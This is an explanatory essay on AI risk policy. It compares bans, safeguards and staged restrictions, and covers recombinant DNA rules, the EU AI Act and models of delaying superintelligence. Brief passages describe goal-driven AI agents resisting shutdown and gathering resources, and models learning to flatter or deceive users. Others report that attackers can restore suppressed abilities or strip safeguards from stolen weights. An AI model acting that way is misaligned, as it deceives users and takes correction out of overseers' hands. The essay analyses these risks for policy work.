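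A ban may not work perfectly either. If other people build the system anyway and the ban removes only 90% of the harm, it beats the safeguards only once H exceeds 550. If it removes 80% or less, it never does. One reason to expect people to get around a ban is that training gets cheaper, so more of them can build what it forbids. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing for GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cost at least $4.6 million, and a claim by the company Mosaic two years later that it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of that.

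Adding another step raises the threshold for a ban further. Suppose the developer could offer the system only to vetted users, which would cost 20 in lost benefits and administration and remove 95% of the harm. Safeguards are then best up to an H of 100, vetted access from 100 to 800, and a ban only above 800. The threshold for a ban has almost tripled, even though the ban and the danger are unchanged.

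The extra step has to be worth having, though. If the capability loss from vetted access were 50 instead of 20, a ban would be better than vetted access whenever H was above 200. At an H of 250, someone who compared only those two would choose a ban, even though ordinary safeguards would be better than either.

Bernardi and colleagues also recommend adaptation, which means reducing the harm that an AI capability does once people have it. Against phishing (messages that trick people into revealing passwords or other secrets), a company can make its staff's contact details harder to find, train staff to recognise the messages, and let very few people open sensitive files. Adaptation reduces H without restricting the system. If H is 400, a ban is better than the safeguards, but if adaptation halves H for less than 15, the safeguards are better again.

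### Two opposite orders

Safety engineers and lawyers both rank measures, but in nearly opposite orders. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who write product standards, sets out the engineers' order. Inherently safe design comes first, which means changing the product itself to remove a hazard or reduce a risk. Guards and protective devices come second, for hazards that design cannot reasonably deal with, and information for users comes last. This order reflects reliability, because a safe design is likely to keep working, while guards can break and people may bypass them or ignore instructions. For example, a toy without small parts protects a child better than a label about choking.

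Under the guide, designers repeat the process until the remaining risk is tolerable, meaning that society accepts it in that context, and they may take cost-effectiveness and the product's purpose into account. British regulation has a stricter stopping rule, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) recommends for AI. A risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", so the person responsible may stop only when further improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. If "grossly" means three times as much, the ban in the worked example beats the safeguards once H exceeds about 92, instead of 275. Feakins and colleagues think the rule also helps with disasters so severe that the loss seems infinite, but an infinite loss outweighs any finite cost, as it does for people with protected values.

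Law and public health start instead with the least restrictive measure that suffices. Under the EU treaties, legislation may not go beyond what is necessary to achieve its aims, so a rule is unlawful if a less burdensome one would work as well. Likewise, health officials should not confine a patient with tuberculosis to a hospital if supervised treatment at home will stop the patient from infecting others. Public health guidance often ranks measures on a ladder, from providing information near the bottom to removing choice at the top.

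A developer who fears that a model will help someone make a dangerous virus gets conflicting advice from the two traditions. Under the engineers' order, the developer first leaves the dangerous texts out of the training data, then adds a filter on the model's answers, and finally warns users in the terms of service. Under the lawyers' order, the developer starts with the terms of service and removes the dangerous texts from the training data only if nothing milder is enough.

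Part of the conflict disappears once "suffices" includes reliability, because a warning that people ignore does not suffice. The rest depends on the expected harm without any measure, H. Suppose a filter causes a capability loss of 5, in the same units as H, and removes 95% of the harm when it works, but there is a one-in-five chance that someone bypasses it completely. It then removes 76% of the harm on average. A design change causes a capability loss of 15 and reliably removes 90%. The filter is better if H is below about 71, and the design change is better if H is higher. If nobody could bypass the filter, it would always be better. The engineers' order therefore suits serious dangers with unreliable guards, and the lawyers' order suits smaller dangers or cases where safe design would sacrifice a lot of capability.

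The engineers' ranking may also not hold for AI. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) arrange AI safeguards in the guide's order, from training data outwards to the model, the surrounding system and society. They warn that changes to the model can be fragile because an attacker can often restore abilities that a developer has suppressed.

### When to restrict a capability

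Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, offer a test that draws on both traditions. They describe misuse as a chain of events: someone obtains the necessary capabilities, misuses them and causes harm, and then society responds. They generally prefer measures late in the chain because more information is available by then. A model's developer cannot tell whether a question about breaking into a network comes from a criminal or from the network's security staff, but the police can tell once someone has broken in. Early measures also tend to block harmless uses along with harmful ones. In 2023, for example, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 refused to draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat.

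They call the balance between the misuse a measure prevents and the good uses it hinders the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, and calculate it by multiplying two ratios:

Value Ratio = (number of misuses × average harm) / (number of uses × average benefit)

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught × effect on each) / (share of good uses caught × effect on each)

The product is the harm prevented for each unit of benefit lost. Leaving aside the cost of running the measure, a product above 1 favours it.

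Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 requests to a model are misuses that each do 500 units of harm, and each of the other 9,990 requests brings 1 unit of benefit. The Value Ratio is about 0.5, so the model does twice as much good as harm. A filter that blocks 26% of the misuses and 9% of the good uses has a Targetedness Ratio of about 2.9. Anderljung and Hazell report these rates for an OpenAI tool that tried to detect AI-written text. The product of the two ratios is about 1.4, so this crude filter prevents more harm than the benefit it blocks. If each misuse did only 300 units of harm, the product would fall below 0.9 and the filter would block more benefit than the harm it prevents.

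The product only compares a measure with doing nothing, so a high product doesn't show that the measure is enough. A very precise filter that catches 1% of misuses could score 50 and leave almost all the harm in place. Anderljung and Hazell partly address this with three conditions that favour restricting capabilities: measures later in the chain are not effective enough, the harm from misuse is large, and a targeted restriction is available.

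Anderljung and Hazell illustrate the conditions with a drug-discovery program called MegaSyn. In 2021, two researchers reversed the program's toxicity setting so that it looked for poisons instead of avoiding them. Within a few hours, running on a 2015 laptop, it listed more than 40,000 toxins, some of which it predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Defending the public against so many poisons would be very difficult, and punishing the attacker afterwards would not help the victims. A targeted restriction is also possible, because a company could offer such a program only through an online service, block compounds above a set toxicity, and approve exceptions for researchers developing antidotes. But MegaSyn's creators used publicly available data and software, so a determined attacker could build another version. Anderljung and Hazell therefore think checks on orders to chemical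 suppliers probably matter more.

The case for restricting a model's capabilities is weaker for phishing. A fraudulent email looks much like a marketing email, so a model that refused to write phishing emails would often refuse to write marketing emails too. Anderljung and Hazell prefer to log suspicious requests and investigate users who make many of them, which has little effect on honest users.

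### Recombinant DNA

Biologists applied a graduated hierarchy to a new technology in the 1970s, when they learned to join genes from different species. This technology, recombinant DNA, could lead to new medicines, but it might also accidentally turn a harmless bacterium into a dangerous one. In 1973, scientists at a conference in New Hampshire voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the risk. A committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg responded in July 1974 with an open letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, including some that might make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, this was the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, and every scientist observed it.

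In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide what should replace the moratorium. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, reported that most of the work should resume under precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. They set out four levels of containment:

| Level | Experiments | Main precautions |
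|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Scientists can assess the hazard accurately and expect very little | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New kinds of organism that are unlikely to be more harmful | Access for laboratory staff only, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
| Moderate | The organism might well cause disease or ecological damage | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, host bacteria that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
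| High | The damage could be severe | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, rigorously tested hosts |

The scientists placed a short list of experiments above these levels and said that nobody should do them yet. The list included work with genes from highly dangerous organisms, work with toxin genes, and any batch of more than 10 litres that could make a harmful product. The scientists admitted that their first estimates of risk would be intuitive, so they wanted protection to be strictest at the beginning and to change as knowledge improved.

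The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned these principles into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines bound only NIH-funded scientists, but other federal agencies adopted them and most companies chose to comply. Members of Congress proposed stricter laws, including a total moratorium until someone had assessed the risks, but none passed.

*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) describes how NIH then loosened the rules. By 1978 they had proved unnecessarily restrictive, and a new version that December included a procedure for changing them. In January 1980, NIH lowered the containment requirements for some experiments with a laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80% of all studies. By July 1981 it had exempted research with that strain altogether. David Baltimore, an Asilomar organiser, and another scientist proposed making the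 whole code voluntary. In 1982 the advisory committee instead voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

The capability loss was modest. In a foreword to the memoir of Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time, the ethicist LeRoy Walters estimates that the restrictions set the research back by two or three years at most. Walters served three terms on the advisory committee, so he is not a neutral judge. He thinks the main fault was the lack of a clear process for revising the first rules, rather than their strictness, because without one any proposed change looked like a violation. Fredrickson adds that the early restrictions made it harder to find out what the real risks were.

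Asilomar is good evidence that a strict regime can loosen as knowledge improves, but weaker evidence that containment works, because the feared organisms never appeared. The scientists also had advantages that AI regulators may lack, since few laboratories could do the work and most depended on public money that NIH could withhold.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sorts uses of AI into a hierarchy of four tiers. Teichmann explains the reasoning behind the tiers in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*.

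The Act bans the uses in its top tier because the EU considers their danger to safety or basic rights intolerable. They include government scoring of citizens' behaviour, subliminal manipulation, and the indiscriminate collection of face images for recognition databases. The police may not identify people in public by their faces in real time, with narrow exceptions for serious crimes, terrorist threats and missing persons.

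The second tier covers high-risk uses, such as marking exams, sorting job applications, assessing creditworthiness, and running power and water supplies. The law permits these uses on the view that their benefits outweigh their risks once proper controls are in place. Developers must manage risks, check their data, keep records and allow for human oversight. Chatbots and deepfakes fall into the third tier, where the main duty is to tell people they are dealing with a machine or artificial content. Everything else, including spam filters, video games and most other AI, has no new obligations.

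The Act uses both of the orders described earlier. Across the tiers, it follows the lawyers' order and applies a heavier measure only where a lighter one would not be enough. Within the high-risk tier, it follows the engineers' order, so developers must first reduce risks through design, then control the remaining risks, and then inform the organisations that use the system. Teichmann reads this duty as the British rule, under which a developer may stop when further reduction would be grossly disproportionate. This reading is generous because neither the original proposal nor the final Act mentions cost at that point.

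Sorting by use also doesn't account for how harm and benefit vary within a tier. One tool for screening job applications may be far more useful or far more biased than another, yet the same duties apply to both. And a general-purpose model has no single use to sort by, so the Act covers such models under separate rules.

In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), duties for uses such as recruitment and exams now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026, and duties for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws begin on 2 August 2028. The same amendment added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

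The postponement leaves a 16-month gap in the middle of the hierarchy because the bans already apply but the main safeguards do not. A milder measure can replace a ban only once it is in force. In the worked example, a system with an expected harm of 100 should have safeguards, but if none are available for 16 months, a temporary ban is better than no measure. Voluntary safeguards and existing laws on discrimination and data protection fill some of the gap, and how much they fill determines whether the delay was worth the relief it gave companies.

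### How the steps can fail

A hierarchy only helps if someone can tell which step a system belongs on. Ziosi and colleagues report that red-teaming before release, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, regularly misses failures. One public competition collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models that seven companies had already put into use. Feakins and colleagues add that testing a finished system is weak evidence of safety. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, and a test flight without a crash is only a small part of the evidence.

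Capability can also grow past a step between tests. Suppose a developer tests a model every six months while its relevant ability doubles every four months. The ability grows almost threefold between tests, so a model just below the danger level at one test could be far above it before the next.

The usual response to both problems is a safety margin. In this example, the developer would have to tighten the safeguards when the model reaches about 35% of the dangerous level. According to Ziosi and colleagues, AI companies often leave such margins out of their own thresholds. A margin also causes false alarms, so it makes more sense before a step that sacrifices little than before a ban. Testing more often reduces the margin the developer needs.

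Several safeguards together can look much stronger than they are. If three safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all three fail once in a thousand attempts. If the same trick defeats all three, they all fail once in ten. With the costs of the worked example, a ban would be justified above an expected harm of 55,000 if the failures are independent, but above only 550 if they are shared. Shared failures are a realistic worry for AI. Bernardi and colleagues point out that someone who has a model's weights can often remove its safeguards cheaply, and a thief who steals the weights escapes every control on the developer's servers at once. The best protection is to combine measures that fail for different reasons, such as adding a chemical supplier's check on its customers, which still works after someone has stolen the model.

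Pressure from competitors or politicians can change the steps in the hierarchy. Loosening a rule can be justified, and NIH was right to relax its guidelines when the evidence improved. But the EU's postponement was not based on any finding that recruitment or exam software was safer than lawmakers had thought.

Automatic triggers, such as capability thresholds, are somewhat resistant to pressure because a regulator or company commits to a measure in advance, so nobody has to argue for it when there is most to lose by adopting it. A company can still rewrite its own trigger, which is a reason to have someone else set it. Ziosi and colleagues note that in US aviation the regulator, not the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Triggers also need an evidence-based procedure for revision, because a trigger that nobody can change would repeat the mistake of the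 1976 guidelines.

Irreversible harm is the hardest problem for a graduated scheme. Tightening measures one step at a time works only if people can still tighten them after an early mistake. If the first failure could be a pandemic, or if the developer has already published the weights, a stricter measure may come too late. The answer in such cases is to start with strict measures and relax them later, as the Asilomar scientists did.

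Starting strict can be right even when the average expected harm is too low to justify a permanent ban. Suppose the choice is between a ban and release with the original safeguards, and there is a 10% chance that the system's expected harm is 2,000 a year and a 90% chance that it is 20. The average is 218, which is below 275, so release with safeguards looks better than a ban and is worth 11.4 a year. But suppose also that a year of tests in isolation would reveal which kind of system it is, while open use would reveal the danger only when disaster happened. The developer could then ban the system for a year and release it afterwards only if it was the safer kind. That plan is worth nothing in the first year and an average of 45.9 in the second, compared with 22.8 over the two years for immediate release.

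The advantage depends entirely on what the developer learns from the tests. If they could not distinguish the two kinds of system, or if the restrictions were too tight for anyone to run the tests, the developer would give up the first year's benefits without learning anything.

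## Delaying superintelligence

A ban on superintelligence causes the largest capability loss of any design restriction, because people would give up everything such a system might discover. At the death rate Bostrom cites, about 62 million people die every year. If superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, a thirty-year delay would allow far more of them than a one-year delay, so it matters what each proposal forbids and when the ban would end.

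### What the proposals forbid

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that such AI will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the statement's launch on 22 October 2025. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures.

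The ban would not affect today's AI, and the statement acknowledges that AI tools may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity". But it doesn't specify who would judge whether a consensus exists, or how anyone could recognise a forbidden project before it succeeded. Detailed proposals therefore limit something measurable, usually the amount of computation used in training, measured in FLOPs (single arithmetical operations).

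In *Close the Gates*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2024) proposes an "indefinite hard limit" on the computation used to train any one neural network, and a second limit on how fast the network runs. He argues that systems beyond these limits should not be built now, and perhaps not ever. He estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 10²⁵ FLOP, and suggests that this may be roughly the point where AI goes from competing with people to surpassing them. He expects the capability loss to be small because systems below the limits could provide nearly all the benefits people really want.

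The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, has drafted a treaty. The treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, since better algorithms could achieve more within the same FLOP limits.

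People could keep using existing models, but the treaty would set a low limit on the computation used to train new ones. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two freely downloadable models from 2025, took four and five times that amount. The capability loss would therefore begin far below superintelligence. Scher and colleagues defend the low limit as a safety margin because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins. They would keep the halt until developers can build superintelligence safely, which they say could take decades.

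Someone would have to decide when to end the delay. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined earlier treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment, and found none with conditions for ending once it had achieved its purpose. A panel of experts could judge whether AI had become safe, but governments might not accept its judgement. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but developers could use the delay to prepare for rapid development afterwards. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limits. Countries could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

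### How much risk the benefits could justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how large a chance of extinction society should accept in return for AI's benefits. In his simplest model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to use it.

Each additional year brings 10% more consumption from then on, at a 1% risk of losing everything. Continuing is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is currently worth about six times a year's consumption, or roughly $250,000 against $40,000. As people grow richer, they value life more relative to consumption, so they should stop when the ratio reaches ten.

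How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and consumption has to grow about 55-fold (e⁴) to raise the ratio from six to ten. At 10% growth a year, this takes 40 years. The chance of surviving all 40 is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so people with these preferences would accept a 33% risk of extinction.

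Economists measure risk aversion with a coefficient, γ, which is 1 for logarithmic utility and higher for stronger aversion. If γ is 2, the ratio reaches ten after only four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk is 4%. If γ is 3, the acceptable risk is 2%. The acceptable risk falls so much because well-being has a ceiling whenever γ is above 1. If γ is 2 and death counts as zero, the average American already has six-sevenths of the well-being that unlimited wealth could bring, and so has much less to gain from growth than to lose by dying.

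The size of the risk from AI matters just as much. If it were 2% a year instead of 1%, society should not run the AI at all, even with logarithmic utility.

Jones then considers a single choice between adopting AI, which carries a one-time, immediate risk of extinction, and never adopting it. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Growth rises from 2% to 10% | Consumption becomes unlimited | Growth rises to 10% and the death rate halves |
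|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the last column, AI lowers the yearly chance of dying from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption does, and they are in the same units as the years lost to extinction. The model discounts the future at 2% a year, 1% for impatience and 1% for the chance of dying. Halving the death rate lowers the discount rate to 1.5%, which makes the same future worth a third more. That gain alone justifies a 25% risk of extinction. Faster growth adds only a little to this if γ is 2 or 3, but much more if γ is about 1.

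Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. In Jones's model, a moderately risk-averse society should reject that risk if AI only makes people richer, but accept it if AI also doubles their lifespans. But the model compares only developing AI now with never developing it, and Jones grants that waiting might make AI safer. He also notes that in the model, a 10% chance of extinction is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, although many people would consider the chance of extinction worse.

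Jones's later paper, *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?* (2025), assumes that someone will build advanced AI. It values a life at about $10 million, the figure US agencies use, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year's GDP per person, which is about $85,000. If the danger lies within the next 10 to 20 years, avoiding it could justify spending 5–10% of income every year.

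How much society should spend depends on how much risk the money removes. In the main example, spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best choice is still to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with other values. The best share averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of the simulations because the risk was very small or the spending did too little. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

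Society could also pay for safety by delaying superintelligence. If the delay lowered incomes by 5% for 20 years, it would cost about $85,000 per person. That would be worth paying to eliminate a 1% risk of extinction, but not to halve it. If the delay also held back cures and made the average person one percentage point more likely to die, it would cancel the whole benefit of eliminating the extinction risk.

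### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

Bostrom's argument centres on those missed cures. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation could kill the patient immediately, but every day without it carries a small risk of death, and the risks add up. Waiting makes sense if a more skilful surgeon may become available, but the patient cannot wait indefinitely.

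His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, with a yearly risk of death of about 0.07%, they could expect around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching is better than never launching when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

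which is true for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

It doesn't follow that anyone should launch at a risk of 97%, because waiting might reduce it. In Bostrom's next model, safety research lowers the risk by a constant percentage each year while people continue to die of other causes. The wait that gives people the most expected years of life is

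t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the answer is negative, launching at once is best.

Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls by a tenth each year, so that r is 0.105. The death rates are 1/40 and 1/1,400. The best wait is then 9.4 years.

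| Wait | Risk at launch | Share of people who die before launch | Expected years of life left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0% | 700 |
| 9.4 years | 18.6% | 21% | 910 |
| 30 years | 2.1% | 53% | 668 |
| 50 years | 0.3% | 71% | 429 |
| For ever | None | 100% | 40 |

After 9.4 years, one more year of research would reduce the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and a launch would probably have saved about four-fifths of them, so the gain and the loss are equal. A thirty-year delay would make the launch much safer but would be slightly worse for people alive today than launching immediately at a 50% risk.

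Many people care less about the distant future than about the next few decades. Discounting future years by 3% a year lowers the limit in the simplest model from 97% to 44%, because most of the 1,400 years then count for very little. It also lengthens the best wait in the example to 11.3 years. But if success would make life much better as well as longer, Bostrom finds that launching sooner is usually best.

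Bostrom also doubts that safety research proceeds at a constant rate. Before anyone has built AGI (AI that can do most mental work as well as people), researchers can study only weaker systems. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it in their research. Bostrom expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, and then diminishing returns. A month of waiting is therefore most useful just after developers reach AGI and before they deploy it widely. He therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In most of his scenarios the best pause lasts months or a few years, and in some it is also worth developing AGI faster so that this period starts sooner.

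Bostrom gives plausible reasons for expecting rapid progress at that point, but no measurements. Scher and colleagues want to stop before AGI because it could automate AI research and lead to far more powerful systems within months or a few years. If they are right, the period Bostrom wants to use for safety work would also be the hardest time to keep control. When to pause depends largely on what happens just after AGI, which is where they disagree.

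### Replies to Bostrom

Bostrom counts only people alive now. Haggstrom finds this restriction striking because Bostrom's earlier work emphasised the enormous number of people who may live in the future. He suspects that the restriction lets Bostrom disown the recommendation if anyone objects. Bostrom states the restriction openly and describes it as one of several ways to look at the problem. He also cites his own 2003 paper, which showed that very long delays can be best when all future people count.

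If, in the same example, only humanity's long-term survival matters and other dangers have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, it is best to wait about 38 years and launch when the risk has fallen to 0.9%. If the initial risk is 10% instead of 50%, the best wait is 22 years, whereas counting only people alive today would favour an immediate launch.

Concern for future people can strengthen or weaken the case for caution. Jones finds that giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk if AI only increases consumption. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. But this result again assumes that society must choose AI now or never. If a delay eventually ends, later generations still get the cures and lose little from the wait. Concern for future people therefore supports a temporary delay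 much better than a permanent ban.

Haggstrom also complains that Bostrom does not mention consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so Haggstrom asks for a solid majority of the world's population. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for a thousand years of life. He offers no survey to support this, but people clearly care about things that a count of life-years leaves out, such as whether humanity continues. According to *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, the organisers' polling found that 64% agreed with the proposed prohibition and 5% supported the status quo. The poll doesn't settle how people would make Bostrom's trade-off, because someone who agrees with a prohibition may not accept an earlier death to have one.

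The best time to launch superintelligence would also differ between people. Bostrom points out that those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so a policy that gives priority to the worst off should favour an earlier launch. He thinks people's concern for their relatives roughly cancels out, since older people may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake and younger people may want to hurry for their parents' sake.

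This assumes that the worst off would receive the treatments. In *The perpetual technological cage*, a signatory of the statement argues that, without a global consensus on building superintelligence, everyone will share the risks but not the benefits. Bostrom's paper sets aside the question of who benefits, but the answer changes his result. If only 1% of people got the 1,400-year lifespan and the rest still had 40 years, the acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 25%. That figure is based on an average across everyone, and for the 99% who would gain no extra years, any risk would be too high. The models also treat death as the worst outcome, although a small group that controlled superintelligence could oppress everyone else for a very long time.

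Haggstrom accepts that superintelligence could greatly extend life. The possibility of getting the same treatments without it challenges the medical argument more directly. Aguirre believes that safer, weaker AI can provide nearly all the benefits people want. If those include treatments for ageing, the capability loss from a delay is much smaller. Bostrom agrees that getting such treatments without superintelligence would justify waiting longer. He thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years. But he doubts that medicine will advance so quickly before superintelligence, partly because new treatments need long trials and take time to reach everyone.

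Bostrom also considers the view that a life of about seventy years is complete and that further years add little, which would favour much longer delays. He rejects this view. He thinks people now undervalue very long lives mainly because old age brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

### The cost of enforcing a delay

Bostrom's calculations assume that somebody can choose a launch date. A real delay needs enforcement, which has its own risks. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk", though they believe the risk is greater on the present course, where governments could use AI for surveillance and propaganda. Under the treaty, the authorities would track new AI chips, use intelligence agencies to find existing ones, put inspectors in data centres and question researchers. A council would govern the system, initially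 with only the United States and China as members. Whoever ran it could decide who else may use large amounts of computing power, and might be reluctant to give up that control.

Weaker enforcement has different problems. Bostrom warns that development could continue in secret, or move into military projects that a national ban exempts. He also describes an "overhang", in which chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, so developers make a sudden and dangerous leap when it ends. Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by restricting research as well as computation, but that requires even more monitoring, so a treaty that left fewer gaps would tend to concentrate more power.

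A delay might also never end. Bostrom suggests that whenever the launch date arrived, the people in charge might prefer to postpone it again. Under a worldwide ban, nobody else could go ahead.

In the worked example, waiting 9.4 years gives people an expected 910 years of life, compared with 700 for an immediate launch. These side effects would eliminate that advantage if the chance of the delay becoming permanent exceeded 24%, or if an overhang doubled the risk at launch, from 18.6% to about 38%. Smaller side effects would only reduce it.

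In the mildest kind of pause, a leading developer uses its lead to do extra safety work. This requires no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive, but current leads last only months.

A government could also build the means to stop large training runs without yet using them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this a "Compute Pause Button". Regulators would control access to the necessary chips, or configure the hardware to let them block training runs above a chosen size. Until somebody used it, most development could continue, so the capability loss would be much smaller than under a ban.

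The ability to stop is valuable because people may later learn how dangerous the system is. Suppose the risk today is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, and tests would show which. In Bostrom's timing model, with the same 10% yearly safety progress, it is best to launch immediately if the risk is 10% and to wait about 15 years if it is 90%. Being able to choose after the tests gives an average of 1,028 expected years of life. Committing in advance to the best fixed delay gives 910, and being unable to stop gives 700. These figures assume the tests are accurate and come in time.

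The means of stopping AI development would have to exist before anyone needed them, and Scher and colleagues warn that monitoring will become harder as chips spread. Building them early would also create some of the powers of control that make a ban dangerous. Finke describes one proposal to share that control, in which countries would jointly hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure. Any of them could stop development by withholding its key, which would prevent a government from continuing alone but also let one government block all the others.

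### Which assumptions reverse the verdict

The table below starts from the example with a 50% initial risk that falls by a tenth each year, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| The initial risk is 10% | None | 10% |
| Safety research reduces the risk by 1% a year | None | 50% |
| Safety research reduces the risk by 50% a year | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
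| People discount future years by 3% | 11.3 years | 15.1% |
| Success adds only 20 years of life | 19.5 years | 6.4% |
| Only humanity's long-term survival matters, with a 0.1% yearly risk from other dangers | 38 years | 0.9% |

For people alive today, the capability loss is a strong objection to a permanent ban if superintelligence would give everyone radically longer lives, but a much weaker objection to a temporary delay. If AI would mainly make people richer, or if medicine could advance nearly as far without superintelligence, people would lose comparatively little from even a long delay, and Jones's results for risk-averse people support refusing a risk of more than a few per cent. Counting future generations also favours a longer delay, provided that it eventually ends and safety keeps improving.

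A higher initial risk doesn't always make waiting worthwhile. At an initial risk of 50%, if safety research removed only 1% of the danger each year, people alive today would be better off with an immediate launch. Given the same slow progress, someone who cared most about humanity's survival could want to wait for centuries. Better estimates of that progress would help determine how long to delay, but would not resolve the disagreement about whose lives should count.

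## Building AI that does not pursue goals of its own

A narrower restriction than a ban on superintelligence would allow very intelligent systems but try to build them without goals, which many researchers consider the main source of danger. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and 12 co-authors proposed such a restriction in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world and answer questions about it without trying to change it.

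### How a Scientist AI would work

Bengio and his co-authors worry that an agent with almost any goal will tend to resist shutdown and gather resources, since both help it achieve the goal. Developers may also create goals by accident. A language model first learns to imitate human writing, including writing by people who want to protect themselves. Developers then reward it for answers users like, which can teach it to flatter or deceive them. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result "implicit agency". LawZero is the non-profit Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025 to develop the Scientist AI.

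The 2025 design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If a doctor asks whether a new drug will lower blood pressure, the system might answer 70%, because some theories that fit the trial results predict that it will and others predict that it won't. The probabilities are calibrated if statements the system rates at 70% turn out to be true about 70% of the time.

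*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how developers could train and use such a system. They would first relabel the training data, turning most sentences into reports of who said what. If a website says that the earth is flat, the system learns only that the website said so. They would treat measurements, proofs and the results of computations as facts. A story in which a robot begs to stay switched on then becomes evidence about its author, and the system has to explain the story instead of imitating it.

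Developers would then train a predictor on this fixed set of data. They would never reward it for what happens after people read its answers, a condition called consequence invariance. Suppose the predictor forecasts that a bank will fail, and the forecast causes a run that makes the bank fail. Developers would not reward the predictor for that forecast coming true. They also may not choose between two versions of the predictor by comparing the results of using them.

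Finally, separate code would use the predictor to estimate how much releasing each answer would raise the chance of some specified harm, compared with withholding it. If the increase is too large, the code would withhold the answer.

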